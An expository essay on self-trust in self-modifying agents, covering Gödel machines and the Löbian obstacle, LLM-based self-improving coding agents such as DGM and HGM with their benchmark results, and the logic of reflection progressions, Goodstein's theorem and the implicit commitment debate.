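A Gödel machine fits the suggester–verifier model if its proof searcher is the suggester and "run *switchprog*" is the suggested action. Its fallback is to keep running its current program, p. When it rewrites itself, it becomes another suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to do the same again, and so on. The fallback contains a verifier that may approve further rewrites, so it is not a simple default such as doing nothing. Schmidhuber's main version also requires the suggested action to be strictly better than the fallback, whereas Fallenstein and Soares require only that it be at least as good.

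If *switchprog* would install another Gödel machine that also reasons in A, the new machine's code guarantees only that it will prove a target theorem in A before each later rewrite. To conclude that those rewrites will be improvements, the present machine needs the same soundness premise that A1 lacked when it tried to approve A0. It could still rewrite itself into machines with weaker theories, but it cannot strengthen A on its own. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its axioms, but his example is replacing or supplementing them with theorems that A already proves.

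To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, the machine has to prove a limit on how good carrying on could be. But A cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If A were inconsistent, the present verifier could approve any program, and the searcher might happen to find a bogus proof in favour of an optimal one. A therefore cannot rule out that carrying on leads to the best possible outcome, and no rewrite can be strictly better than that. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the verifier cannot prove any action strictly better than the fallback.

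That conclusion is too broad for a machine that loses rewards while it searches. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, while the machine's initial problem solver is still carrying out a long preparation that earns no reward. Suppose that *switchprog* starts pressing the lever at once. Even if the present verifier were about to approve an optimal program by luck, that program would start later and miss some rewards. The machine can therefore prove that switching is strictly better without assuming that A is consistent. It also doesn't need to trust a successor's proofs, because a program that only presses a lever does not search for proofs.

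### A faster subroutine

The lever example is a special case because its rewrite ends self-improvement. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases the machine will keep its proof searcher and only speed up some of the searcher's subroutines or change the order in which it generates proofs. He gives the example of a rewrite that makes one of these subroutines twice as fast, and says it may be easy to prove that this is worth the negligible time the rewrite takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

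It is hard to see how A could prove that a faster proof searcher is better. A faster searcher examines more proofs before the machine's life ends, so it may approve more rewrites, or the same ones sooner. This helps if the rewrites are good, but if A were inconsistent, the faster searcher might reach a disastrous rewrite that the slower one would never have reached in its lifetime. Being faster therefore makes a searcher better only if the target theorems that A proves are true, and A does not prove that in general.

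A also cannot rule out that the machine would do better to keep the slow searcher, because that searcher might make a lucky mistake. If A were inconsistent, the slow searcher might be one step away from approving an optimal program on the basis of a bogus proof. Installing the new subroutine takes time and changes the contents of memory, after which the searcher might approve something else.

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The optimality theorem then states that switching is at least as good as waiting. This allows rewrites that provably make no difference, but the machine still cannot adopt the faster subroutine, because in both of the scenarios above the new machine does strictly worse than the old one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026)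 keeps both forms of the theorem for its own self-improving program, which it proves equivalent to a Gödel machine. If the two are equivalent, the program has the same difficulties as well as the same guarantee.

None of this proves that a Gödel machine can never speed itself up. Fallenstein and Soares give each difficulty about a paragraph, and they establish only that their own proof of safe self-modification "does not go through for Gödel machines". A machine that compares two particular programs may not need to trust either of them. Suppose A proves that the old and new machines would approve the same programs in the same order, and that in this environment it never hurts to do the same things sooner. Then the new machine is at least as good as the old one even if A is inconsistent, because any bad rewrite would affect both. One of Schmidhuber's example tasks, which gives a reward of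 1/t for settling Goldbach's conjecture at time t, favors speed in roughly this way. But target theorems refer to particular times, and proof techniques can read a memory that keeps changing, so a faster machine would not usually approve exactly the same programs.

A known and finite lifetime could, in principle, provide another way to avoid the obstacle. Whether the searcher will find a bogus proof within a given number of steps is a finite question, which A can settle by calculation. Schmidhuber similarly dismisses Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, because the theorem concerns infinite domains and a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events. However, the obvious calculation is to run through the whole search in advance for every input the machine might receive, which would take far more time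 than the faster subroutine could save.

The critique does not refute the optimality theorem, which applies only to rewrites for which the machine has already proved a target theorem. It does cast doubt on how often the machine will prove one for a rewrite that keeps the proof searcher, and those rewrites distinguish a Gödel machine from a program that improves itself once. Schmidhuber's remark about humans does not remove this doubt. People who believe that A is sound have a good argument for the faster subroutine. The machine can prove everything that argument needs except the soundness of A, so it cannot use the argument.

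### Tests in place of proofs

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on implementing the Gödel machine in the early 2010s. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible implementation until powerful agents based on large language models became available. However, the machine that those agents made feasible does not use the proofs.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof requirement because most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, may confuse a coding agent on tasks it was not designed for. Their system, DGM, tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that gives it tools and working procedures. The model stays fixed, and the agent edits the code. In each round, DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring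 those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and builds it into its code. DGM then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weak agents can stay in the archive because their descendants may be strong.

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent makes requested changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%, and 30.7% of Polyglot, up from 14.2%. DGM did better than both a version in which the original agent made all the modifications and one that kept no archive, so both self-modification and the archive contributed.

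Löb's theorem no longer applies when tests replace proofs, because the system never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable. It relies instead on the empirical assumption that an agent with a higher score on coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this often fails, since a high-scoring agent may have worse descendants than a lower-scoring one. Their system, HGM, therefore rates an agent by the share of tests that it and all its descendants have passed so far. HGM reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified and outperformed DGM on both benchmarks.

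Schmidhuber is a co-author of this paper, which calls the reliance on formal proofs "practically challenging". It also has a theorem connecting HGM with the original machine. If one knew for certain how good the best descendant of each agent would be, one could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that:

- only the final agent's performance matters;
- one can repeat tests without earlier ones affecting later ones;
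- each rewrite costs one unit of a fixed budget;
- proofs cost nothing.

An oracle for the quality of descendants gives the true answer, so the theorem avoids the question of whether a machine can trust what its successors prove. Better theorem provers would make proofs easier to find in practice, but they would not remove the Löbian obstacle, which limits what A can prove however fast the search is.

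*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, places DGM and HGM in the same line of work as Gödel Agent, an earlier system that edits its own code while running. More systems followed in 2026. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search but gives the agents more evidence for each rewrite. An agent can compare its attempts at several tasks to find a recurring weakness or, when it fails a task, study how an agent from another lineage handled it. Liu and colleagues compared MGM with HGM using the same starting agent, model and number of tests.

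| System | Underlying model | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM (Zhang and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o3-mini when tested on Polyglot | 20.0% to 50.0% | 14.2% to 30.7% |
| HGM, rerun by Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% to 73.3% | 50.8% to 77.9% |
| MGM (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% to 78.3% | 50.8% to 93.2% |

The figures for DGM are not comparable with the others, because the newer model already scored 68.3% on SWE-bench Verified before any self-modification. MGM's lead over HGM on that benchmark is also small, at five percentage points, or three tasks in the 60-task subset that both ran on. Its lead on Polyglot is much larger, and the agent MGM developed there also improved on other benchmarks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, for instance, that agent rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, while HGM's fell to 13.3%. Liu and colleagues caution that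 better evidence does not guarantee a correct rewrite.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) stay somewhat closer to the original idea. Their framework accepts a rewrite only with a statistical certificate that it improves performance on a specified measure, and it limits the total risk of error across the series of rewrites instead of judging each one separately. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a proof. A stricter test lets fewer harmful rewrites through, but it also rejects more useful ones and takes more resources to run.

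Another difference that matters for self-trust is that a Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, including the part that decides which rewrites to accept, while DGM's agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In DGM, a fixed procedure also determines what each agent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. Its agents gained about as much as DGM on Polyglot, and they also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where earlier systems struggled without customization. Some of what they learned about improving themselves, such as keeping a memory of past attempts, carried over to new kinds of task. But the main experiments keep the evaluation and the method of choosing parents fixed, so the agents still cannot rewrite the test used to evaluate their successors.

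## Adding a theory's soundness as a new axiom, again and again

In the hierarchy that lets one proof-based agent approve another, each parent reasons in its successor's theory plus uniform reflection for that theory. Logicians had been building such hierarchies since the 1930s for a different purpose. A consistent theory T that contains PA does not prove its own consistency, Con(T). One can add Con(T) as an axiom, but the enlarged theory does not prove its own consistency either, so one can add that too, and so on. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing asked how much of arithmetic one could prove by continuing this process into the infinite ordinals.

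### The stages of a progression

A progression of theories starts from a theory T, which is stage 0. Stage α+1 adds to stage α an axiom or schema stating that stage α is reliable. At a limit ordinal such as ω, the stage is the union of all earlier stages. The simplest progression adds only consistency at each step. Turing added a version of local reflection restricted to sentences of one form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*. Solomon Feferman later studied progressions that add uniform reflection, in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962).

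If T is sound, the axioms added at each step are true, so every stage is sound. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this, because T can be consistent and still falsely prove its own inconsistency. Adding the axiom that T is consistent then produces a contradiction at the first step. Turing recognized this risk in his main example, which started from a version of the system of *Principia Mathematica*. He thought it would be "most unsound" to rely on that system as a foundation, because nobody knew whether everything it proved about numbers was true.

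Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft calls the theories in its hierarchy T+1, T+2 and so on. Each adds uniform reflection for the one before, and T+ω is the union of all the finite stages. If both start from PA, these theories have the same theorems as the first stages of Feferman's progression, up to and including stage ω. Turing's progression is built the same way, but it adds local reflection, which is weaker than uniform reflection.

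Beyond stage ω, one has to specify the progression as well as the ordinal. Stage ω+1 asserts that stage ω is sound, so its axioms must include a description of stage ω. Because stage ω has infinitely many axioms, this description is in effect a program that generates them. Two programs can generate the same axioms even though PA cannot prove that they do, and the soundness assertion may then have different consequences depending on which program it uses. Turing therefore treated a limit stage as depending on the rule that forms the sequence, as well as on the theories in it. He showed that for his progression the choice of rule does not affect the theorems up to stage ω, but can affect them at stage ω+1.

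To keep track of the rules, logicians now usually use Stephen Kleene's system of notations, O. A notation is a number that names an ordinal. The number 0 names the ordinal 0. If n names α, then the number suc(n) names α+1. If a program e lists notations for larger and larger ordinals without end, then lim(e) names their limit. An ordinal from ω upward has many notations, because many programs list sequences that approach the same limit.

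### Turing's theorem and its trick

A Π₁ sentence has the form "every number passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test. Fermat's Last Theorem, which was still unproved in 1939, has this form because a single number can code the numbers in a possible counterexample. Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence there is a notation for ω+1 whose stage proves it. Surprisingly, this seems to mean that adding consistency once for each finite number, and then once more, is enough to prove any true Π₁ sentence.

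The proof is short. Let φ be the sentence "every number passes the test".

1. Write a program e that, given n, tests the numbers from 0 to n. If they all pass, e outputs the usual notation for n. If one fails, e outputs suc(lim(e)), the notation for the stage just after the limit of its own list. A program can refer to its own code, so this is possible.
2. Let U be the union of the stages that e lists, and let U⁺ be U plus the axiom Con(U).
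3. Suppose some number fails the test. Then e's list includes U⁺, so U contains every axiom of U⁺, including Con(U). By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent.
4. So if U is consistent, φ is true. PA can carry out this argument.
5. Con(U) is an axiom of U⁺, so U⁺ proves φ.

If φ is true, e lists the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, U is stage ω, and U⁺ is stage ω+1. If φ is false, the derivation of φ in U⁺ still works, but lim(e) does not name an ordinal, U is inconsistent, and U⁺ proves every statement. To know that U⁺ is a trustworthy stage, one has to know that e never finds a number that fails, which means knowing that φ is true. Turing pointed this out using Fermat's Last Theorem, and called his completeness theorem "of no value".

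The proof does not use the infinitely many consistency axioms below ω, as Torkel Franzén observed in *Progressions of theories* (2003). It goes to ω+1 only because a limit is the first place where the rules allow an unusual description of a theory. If the rules allow unusual descriptions from the start, a single step is enough. T can then be described as "the axioms of T, and also 0=1 if some number fails the test", which describes exactly the axioms of T when φ is true. The assertion that the theory so described is consistent immediately implies φ.

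### Feferman's theorem and the sharper bounds

Turing hoped to extend his result to Π₂ sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass this test". One example is the statement that there are infinitely many twin primes. However, local reflection is not enough to prove all true Π₂ sentences, no matter how many times one adds it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof that some true Π₂ sentences are not provable at any stage of the progression. It compares the progression with a theory T*, which consists of T and every true Π₁ sentence. No computer can list the axioms of T*, but the comparison doesn't require this. Suppose that T* contains one stage, and consider an axiom □φ → φ that the next stage adds. If the earlier stage does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π₁ sentence, so T* proves it and hence the axiom. If the earlier stage does prove φ,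 then T* proves φ too, and hence the axiom. So T* contains every stage of the progression. By a standard result about the complexity of arithmetical truth, some true Π₂ sentences are not provable in T*, and therefore not at any stage.

The proof fails for uniform reflection because a single uniform reflection axiom covers infinitely many instances, and T* may prove each instance separately without proving the general statement. Feferman showed that if one starts from PA and adds uniform reflection at each step, then for every true sentence of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has, there is a notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) whose stage proves it.

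Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2025) give a much simpler one in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. They iterate reflection along computable orderings of numbers instead of ordinal notations. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct an ordering that is a well-ordering exactly when φ is true.

The idea is to search for a function that supplies the counterexamples needed to refute φ. Such a function exists exactly when φ is false. The finite attempts to write it down form a tree, in which a branch ends when its attempt fails, so the tree has an infinite branch exactly when φ is false. We can then put the nodes in a linear order ≺, with each node after all its descendants, so that an infinite branch becomes an endless descent.

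Pakhomov and colleagues then show that PA with induction along ≺ proves φ. Their proof uses ACA₀, a theory of both numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same purely arithmetical sentences as PA. They complete the argument by using Löb's theorem to show that iterated uniform reflection supplies the induction along ≺.

Let θ be the statement that each stage a of the iteration proves induction along ≺ up to any earlier point b. Suppose PA proves θ. Then PA proves that stage b proves induction up to every c before b. Stage a includes uniform reflection for stage b, so it proves induction up to every such c, and hence up to b. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if θ is provable, then θ holds. By Löb's theorem, PA proves θ. The same theorem prevents an agent from trusting its equal. Here it replaces the induction along the whole ordering that one would otherwise expect,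 which PA could not justify.

The new approach also gives better bounds. A Πₖ sentence has k alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with "for every". Pakhomov and colleagues prove that an ordering of type ωⁿ+1 is enough for any true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence, and that an ordering of type ωⁿ or less is not always enough, even for true Π₂ₙ sentences. With n = 1, every true Π₂ or Π₃ sentence is provable along some ordering of type ω+1, but some true Π₂ sentence is not provable along any ordering of type ω. Every arithmetical truth is therefore provable along an ordering of type below ω^ω, which is far smaller than Feferman's bound. If the orderings must be given by Kleene's notations, the upper bound rises to ωⁿ⁺¹+1, which is still below ω^ω.

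None of this gives a usable way to decide which arithmetical sentences are true. Given any φ, a computer can write down the ordering and start generating the corresponding theories. But these theories prove φ whether or not it is true, and trusting them requires knowing that the ordering is a well-ordering, which amounts to knowing that φ is true. Nor could a computer list enough genuine notations to cover every arithmetical truth, because it could then list the truths themselves, which is impossible. Franzén adds that a person who could recognise every notation in O could settle every question of arithmetic without Feferman's theorem, because deciding which numbers are notations is at least as hard as deciding which arithmetical sentences are true.

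Turing divided mathematical reasoning into "ingenuity", which a machine can replace with a sufficiently long search, and "intuition", the unaided judgment that something is correct. He hoped to confine intuition to a single kind of step. In an ordinal logic, his term for a progression of this kind, that step is recognising that an expression names an ordinal. He also considered ranking theorems by depth, according to the smallest ordinal needed to prove them. This ranking makes sense only if all expressions for the same ordinal give the same theorems. Turing proved that, with almost any reasonable notation for ordinals, a logic that meets this condition cannot be complete.

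### What one step of uniform reflection adds

The first step, from PA to PA plus uniform reflection, uses none of the tricks with notations and already yields new theorems of ordinary arithmetic. A well-known example comes from a paper Reuben Goodstein published in 1944.

A number in complete base b is written as a sum of powers of b, with the exponents written the same way, then their exponents, and so on. In complete base 3, for example, 34 is 3³ + 3·2 + 1. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, changes each 3 to a 4, which gives 4⁴ + 4·2 + 1, or 265. The simplest Goodstein sequences start with a number in complete base 2. Each step raises the base by one in this way and then subtracts 1. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0.

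Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces every occurrence of the base in each term with ω, so that 4 = 2² becomes ω^ω, 26 = 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 = 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Raising the base makes the number larger but leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 then makes the ordinal smaller. Since the ordinals are all below ε₀ and cannot decrease forever, the sequence must end.

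For a particular starting number m, the first ordinal is a particular ordinal below ε₀, and PA can justify induction that far. So PA proves that the sequence from m ends. PA can also verify that this method works for every m, and so it proves

for every m, □(the sequence from m ends)

But PA does not prove that for every m the sequence from m ends. Uniform reflection lets us derive the second statement from the first. Weaver's example about codes of proofs of 0=1 has the same gap, but here the general statement is about a simple calculation with numbers and does not mention proofs.

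Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used Goodstein's theorem as an example in 2013 and noted that they still had to check it. The answer could already be deduced from Goodstein's 1944 paper and Kreisel and Lévy's *Reflection principles and their use for establishing the complexity of axiomatic systems* (1968). Freund's *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) cites the latter for the theorem that, over PA, uniform reflection is equivalent to induction up to ε₀ for every arithmetical formula. Induction up to ε₀ is exactly what Goodstein's proof needs, so PA plus uniform reflection proves that every Goodstein sequence ends.

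One direction of Kreisel and Lévy's theorem works like the Goodstein example. PA proves that, for each ordinal below ε₀, it can prove induction up to that ordinal, and uniform reflection turns this into induction up to ε₀. For the harder direction, *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) describes translating a proof in PA into an infinite proof, in which one may infer "for every x, φ(x)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Removing all the cuts, which are steps that go through a lemma, leaves a proof in which no formula is more complex than the conclusion. Arithmetic can therefore define truth for the formulas in this proof, because their complexity is limited, even though it cannot define truth for all its sentences. Induction up to ε₀ then shows that every line of the proof is true, including the conclusion.

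In a separate result published in 1982, Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA alone does not prove the general statement. Goodstein had nearly found a similar result forty years earlier. According to Rathjen, Goodstein claimed in the version he submitted in 1942 that number theory could not prove his theorem. Paul Bernays, who refereed the paper, objected that the theorem could not even be stated in PA, because it covered every way of raising the base, including ways that no formula of PA describes. Goodstein removed the claim. If he had instead restricted the theorem to sequences that a simple kind of program can generate, the claim would have been correct and would have followed from Gentzen's work.

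Goodstein's theorem needs only a small part of uniform reflection. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), the restricted theorem that Goodstein could have stated is equivalent over PA to the 1-consistency of PA. 1-consistency means that whenever PA proves that some number passes a mechanical test, some number does pass it.

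By contrast, adding local reflection to PA never makes Goodstein's theorem provable, however many times one repeats the step. Every stage of Turing's progression from PA is contained in PA plus the true Π₁ sentences. Freund points out that adding true Π₁ sentences to a theory does not enlarge the set of computable functions that it can prove have a value for every input. The function that gives the length of each Goodstein sequence grows faster than every function that PA can prove has a value for every input, so the extra axioms do not help. The choice between the two schemas therefore affects which programs an agent can prove will always finish.

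Local reflection still has mathematical content. Freund considers collections of finite binary trees that a computer can list. Every such collection contains finitely many trees such that each tree in the collection has at least one of them embedded in it. Adding this fact to PA, with one axiom for each collection, is equivalent to adding local reflection for sentences of the form "there is an x such that for every y, x and y pass a given test".

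### Measuring a theory by how far one has to climb

If one may choose any ordinal notation, the length of a progression needed to prove a sentence does not indicate how hard the sentence is to prove, because all arithmetical truths appear below a fixed ordinal. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore call Feferman's theorem a negative result. The length becomes informative if one fixes a natural notation in advance, such as the usual way of writing ordinals below ε₀ as sums of powers of ω. Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions*, attributes this approach particularly to Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev, and contrasts it with the one Turing began.

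One can measure a theory by choosing a weak starting theory and a class of sentences, then finding the stage of the progression that proves the same sentences of that class as the theory being measured. PA proves the same Π₁ sentences as a weak theory of arithmetic with consistency added ε₀ times, so its measurement for Π₁ sentences is ε₀. For PA plus Con(PA), it is ε₀ + ε₀. With Π₂ sentences and a correspondingly stronger reflection principle, the measurement is ε₀ for both theories, because adding Con(PA) does not help to prove that any new computable function always has a value. A theory may therefore have different measurements for different classes of sentences. *Turing-Taylor expansions for arithmetic theories* (2014) reports that Beklemishev compares this to a Taylor series, with each reflection principle playing the part of a term.

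The method also compares principles by how many times each must be added to get the same result. A theorem of Sergei Goryachev, which Freund uses, shows that adding local reflection to PA once yields the same new Π₁ sentences as adding consistency at every finite stage. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) extends the method to theories that can express statements about sets of numbers.

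Each step in the 2013 draft's hierarchy, which starts from PA, extends induction to larger ordinals. PA justifies induction up to every ordinal below ε₀, PA+1 up to every ordinal below ε₁ (the next solution of ω^α = α after ε₀), and PA+2 up to every ordinal below ε₂. An agent that begins in PA+7 starts with induction below ε₇ and loses one of these levels each time it hands over to a successor.

### Climbing and descending

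A logician who moves from PA to PA+1 can prove Goodstein's theorem and the general theorem about the hydra game. If an agent that reasons in PA+1 builds a successor that reasons in PA, the successor can prove neither. The logician is interested in what the strongest theory proves, but the agent's designers care more about how many weaker theories lie below it, because each successor the agent approves has to reason in a weaker theory and so can prove less.

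The two uses also differ in who makes the judgment that Turing called intuition, and when. A logician climbing the sequence has to judge at each step that the next axioms are true, and whether accepting a theory commits one to doing so is disputed. An agent moving down the sequence needs no such judgment, because its own theory already includes the soundness of the theories below it, but its designers have to make the whole judgment in advance. An agent that must be able to rewrite itself a thousand times has to start in T+1000, and if T+1000 is not sound, the first agent may already prove that a disastrous act is safe.

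An agent that starts at T+ω can put off choosing n until it builds its successor. T+ω includes uniform reflection for T+n for each n, so the agent can approve a successor that reasons in T+1000 or in T+1,000,000. But it has to settle on a particular n first, because it cannot prove that T+n is consistent for every n at once. A contradiction in T+ω would use only finitely many axioms and so would already appear in some T+n. If the agent could prove that every T+n is consistent, it could therefore prove that T+ω is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for an agent reasoning in T+ω.

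Designers who want to start above ω also have to choose a notation, and Turing's trick shows how that choice can go wrong. A label that looks like a name for ω+1 may be one only if some unproved sentence is true. An agent that reasoned in the corresponding theory would immediately prove that sentence, and if the sentence were false, the agent could prove anything. Designers can avoid this by fixing a natural notation before starting, as Schmerl and Beklemishev do when measuring the strength of theories. The descent is then trustworthy as long as the theory at the top is sound, but it still ends.

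## Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

An agent that reasons in T accepts the conclusion of every proof in T that it checks, but it does not accept the general rule that whatever T proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this a "seeming defect of reflectivity". Philosophers of logic debate the same gap in human reasoners. Many hold that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to statements that do not follow from its axioms, such as that the theory is consistent or sound. Walter Dean named this view the implicit commitment thesis in a 2015 paper that argues against it.

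People who build an agent to act on proofs in T presumably accept T. If accepting T commits them to its soundness, the agent lacks a belief that they ought to have. If accepting T doesn't commit them to this, the agent might be reasoning correctly when it refuses to approve another agent that acts on proofs in T.

### From the axioms to soundness

Someone who accepts T can argue for its soundness like this:

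1. The axioms of T are true, since accepting them means believing them.
2. The rules of inference lead from truths only to truths.
3. Each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. By induction on the length of the proof, every line is true.
4. So whatever T proves is true.
5. If "φ" is true, then φ. So if T proves φ, then φ.

The last line is the soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem T cannot carry out this argument in general. The difficulty is in step 3, which uses induction on truth, a property that arithmetic cannot define. The argument requires adding a truth predicate to T, with axioms such as "a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are", and extending induction to sentences that contain the predicate. Halbach (2026) notes in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that these additions are enough to prove the soundness of any theory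 given by finitely many axioms and schemes, such as PA.

It is debatable whether someone who accepts T has already accepted the additions. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) points out that a person who accepts both T and the truth axioms is explicitly committed to T's soundness, because it follows from them by an ordinary proof. The question is then what justifies the truth axioms.

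Solomon Feferman thought that accepting T brings such additions with it. In his 1962 paper on progressions of theories, he wrote that a reflection principle expresses "a certain trust" in the axioms so far. In *Reflecting on incompleteness* (1991), he described the stronger systems as ones whose acceptability is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". He also replaced the progression through the ordinals with a single extension, the reflective closure, which adds predicates for truth and falsehood. It supplies step 3 by treating induction as open-ended, so that a person who accepts induction accepts it for any property they later learn to express, including truth. However, Feferman conceded that one of the substitutions this involves was the weakest point in his case, and Weaver, in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, argues that no reading of the symbols makes sense of that substitution.

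### Accepting each statement but not all of them

Weaver's own argument for going beyond a theory does not need a truth predicate. It concerns predicativists, who hold that one may build sets only from sets one already has. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently concluded that predicativists can prove that each ordinal below a certain ordinal, Γ₀, is well-ordered, but not that Γ₀ itself is. Weaver objects that if we can show that a rational person would accept each statement in a set S, that person should be able to see this too, and could then go beyond S, for instance by asserting that S is consistent.

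The objection is especially strong for Γ₀. A sequence of smaller ordinals approaches Γ₀, and essentially the same argument shows, at each step, that if one ordinal in the sequence is well-ordered, so is the next. Someone who understands induction should therefore be able to conclude that all of them are well-ordered, and then that Γ₀ is too.

The Γ₀ debate also depends on the difference between following a rule and believing a general statement. Georg Kreisel held that a predicativist who has proved that a is an ordinal notation may accept anything that stage a of a certain progression proves. But they may not assert "for every a, if a is an ordinal notation, then what stage a proves is true", which would take them past Γ₀. Kreisel first explained this by saying that the general statement relies on the concept of predicative proof, which does not belong to predicative mathematics. Weaver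 replies that one could just as well say that predicativists may use modus ponens in each case but may not accept it as a general principle, because the general principle relies on the concept of predicative truth.

The agent that reasons in T is in a similar position, since it follows the rule "given a proof, accept its conclusion" but lacks the corresponding general statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft quotes part of Weaver's discussion. The full passage gives reasons why a person might be unable to go beyond S. They might be a finitist who does not recognise infinite sets, or their language might be unable to express the consistency of S. They might also know that each statement has a proof they would accept, yet be unable to go from this to accepting them all. Weaver finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would block that last step.

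### Dean's stable standpoints

Dean describes two standpoints from which going beyond a theory might be unjustified. He calls a theory epistemically stable if some view of the foundations of mathematics justifies it but nothing stronger.

Daniel Isaacson, for example, argues that PA contains all the purely arithmetical truths, those we can see to be true directly from our grasp of the natural numbers. To see that PA's Gödel sentence is true, we also have to understand it as a statement about provability in PA and recognise that PA is consistent, both of which go beyond a grasp of the numbers. Someone could therefore accept PA on Isaacson's grounds without having the same kind of reason to accept its soundness.

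The other example is finitism as William Tait describes it. Tait's finitist can justify each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory of functions definable by simple recursions, but cannot accept the theory as a whole. The finitist has no general concept of a function, and so cannot formulate the claim that all such definitions are legitimate.

Brauer responds by narrowing the thesis to people who accept T under a description that lets them recognise all its axioms as statements they accept. The finitist has no such description of primitive recursive arithmetic. Brauer concedes more to Isaacson, accepting that a very clever animal might reason in PA without having the general concept of a proof and would then have no commitment to PA's soundness, though people who have that concept would.

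A proof-based agent does not obviously fall under either exception. It has a complete description of T's axioms, and it must reason about proofs in T to establish how its successor will behave. If a program can have commitments at all, this one looks more like Brauer's mathematician than the animal.

Dean also objects that the thesis implies too much. Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to induction up to ε₀, so anyone who accepts PA would also be committed to that induction. Brauer doesn't find this implausible and sees little prospect of settling the disagreement by argument. Nicolai and Piazza, in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* (2019), propose as a compromise that everyone who accepts a theory is bound to accept a fixed core of principles about truth, which yields no new theorems of arithmetic. They hold that any further commitments depend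 on why the person accepts the theory.

### Justification, believability and entitlement

Brauer's positive argument uses certainty instead of the truth predicate. A person is mathematically certain of a statement if they have no mathematical reason to doubt it. Suppose someone is certain of T's axioms but doubts that if T proves φ, then φ. Their doubt requires a plausible scenario in which φ follows from the axioms but is false. At least one axiom would have to be false in that scenario, but they have no mathematical reason to doubt any of the axioms.

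This argument gives only local reflection, whereas the parent's argument for building its successor uses uniform reflection, which is stronger. Brauer is neutral about uniform reflection, which seems to require also knowing that every number has a name. Halbach is less willing to treat the rules as obviously sound, because logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating them.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, do reach uniform reflection. They assume two principles about the commitments of a person with a justified belief in a theory:

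- **Invariance:** If a simple procedure turns every proof in U into a proof in T of the same conclusion, and a weak theory of arithmetic can verify this, then anyone who accepts T has all the commitments of someone who accepts U.
- **Axiomatic reflection:** If the weak theory proves that, for every n, φ(n) is an axiom of U, then anyone who accepts U has a commitment to "for every n, φ(n)".

To derive uniform reflection for T, let U have all the axioms of T, along with the axiom "if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)" for each pair of numbers n and p. T can prove each of these axioms. If p does code such a proof, T proves φ(n), and the conditional follows. If p does not, T proves this by calculation, and the conditional follows trivially. By invariance, anyone who accepts T has the commitments of someone who accepts U. By axiomatic reflection, these include the statement that the conditional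 holds for all n and p, which is uniform reflection.

The two principles require a weak theory to verify the procedure, which prevents them from proving too much. Second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, is much stronger than PA. If it is consistent, then PA can prove, for each n, that no number below n codes a contradiction in it. Without this requirement, accepting PA would therefore commit one to the consistency of second-order arithmetic. Łełyk and Nicolai conclude that justified belief in a theory extends to uniform reflection, and that Dean's notion of stability is less appealing than it seemed. But axiomatic reflection itself goes from each instance to the general statement, so someone who accepts Isaacson's standpoint could reject it for the same reason they reject soundness.

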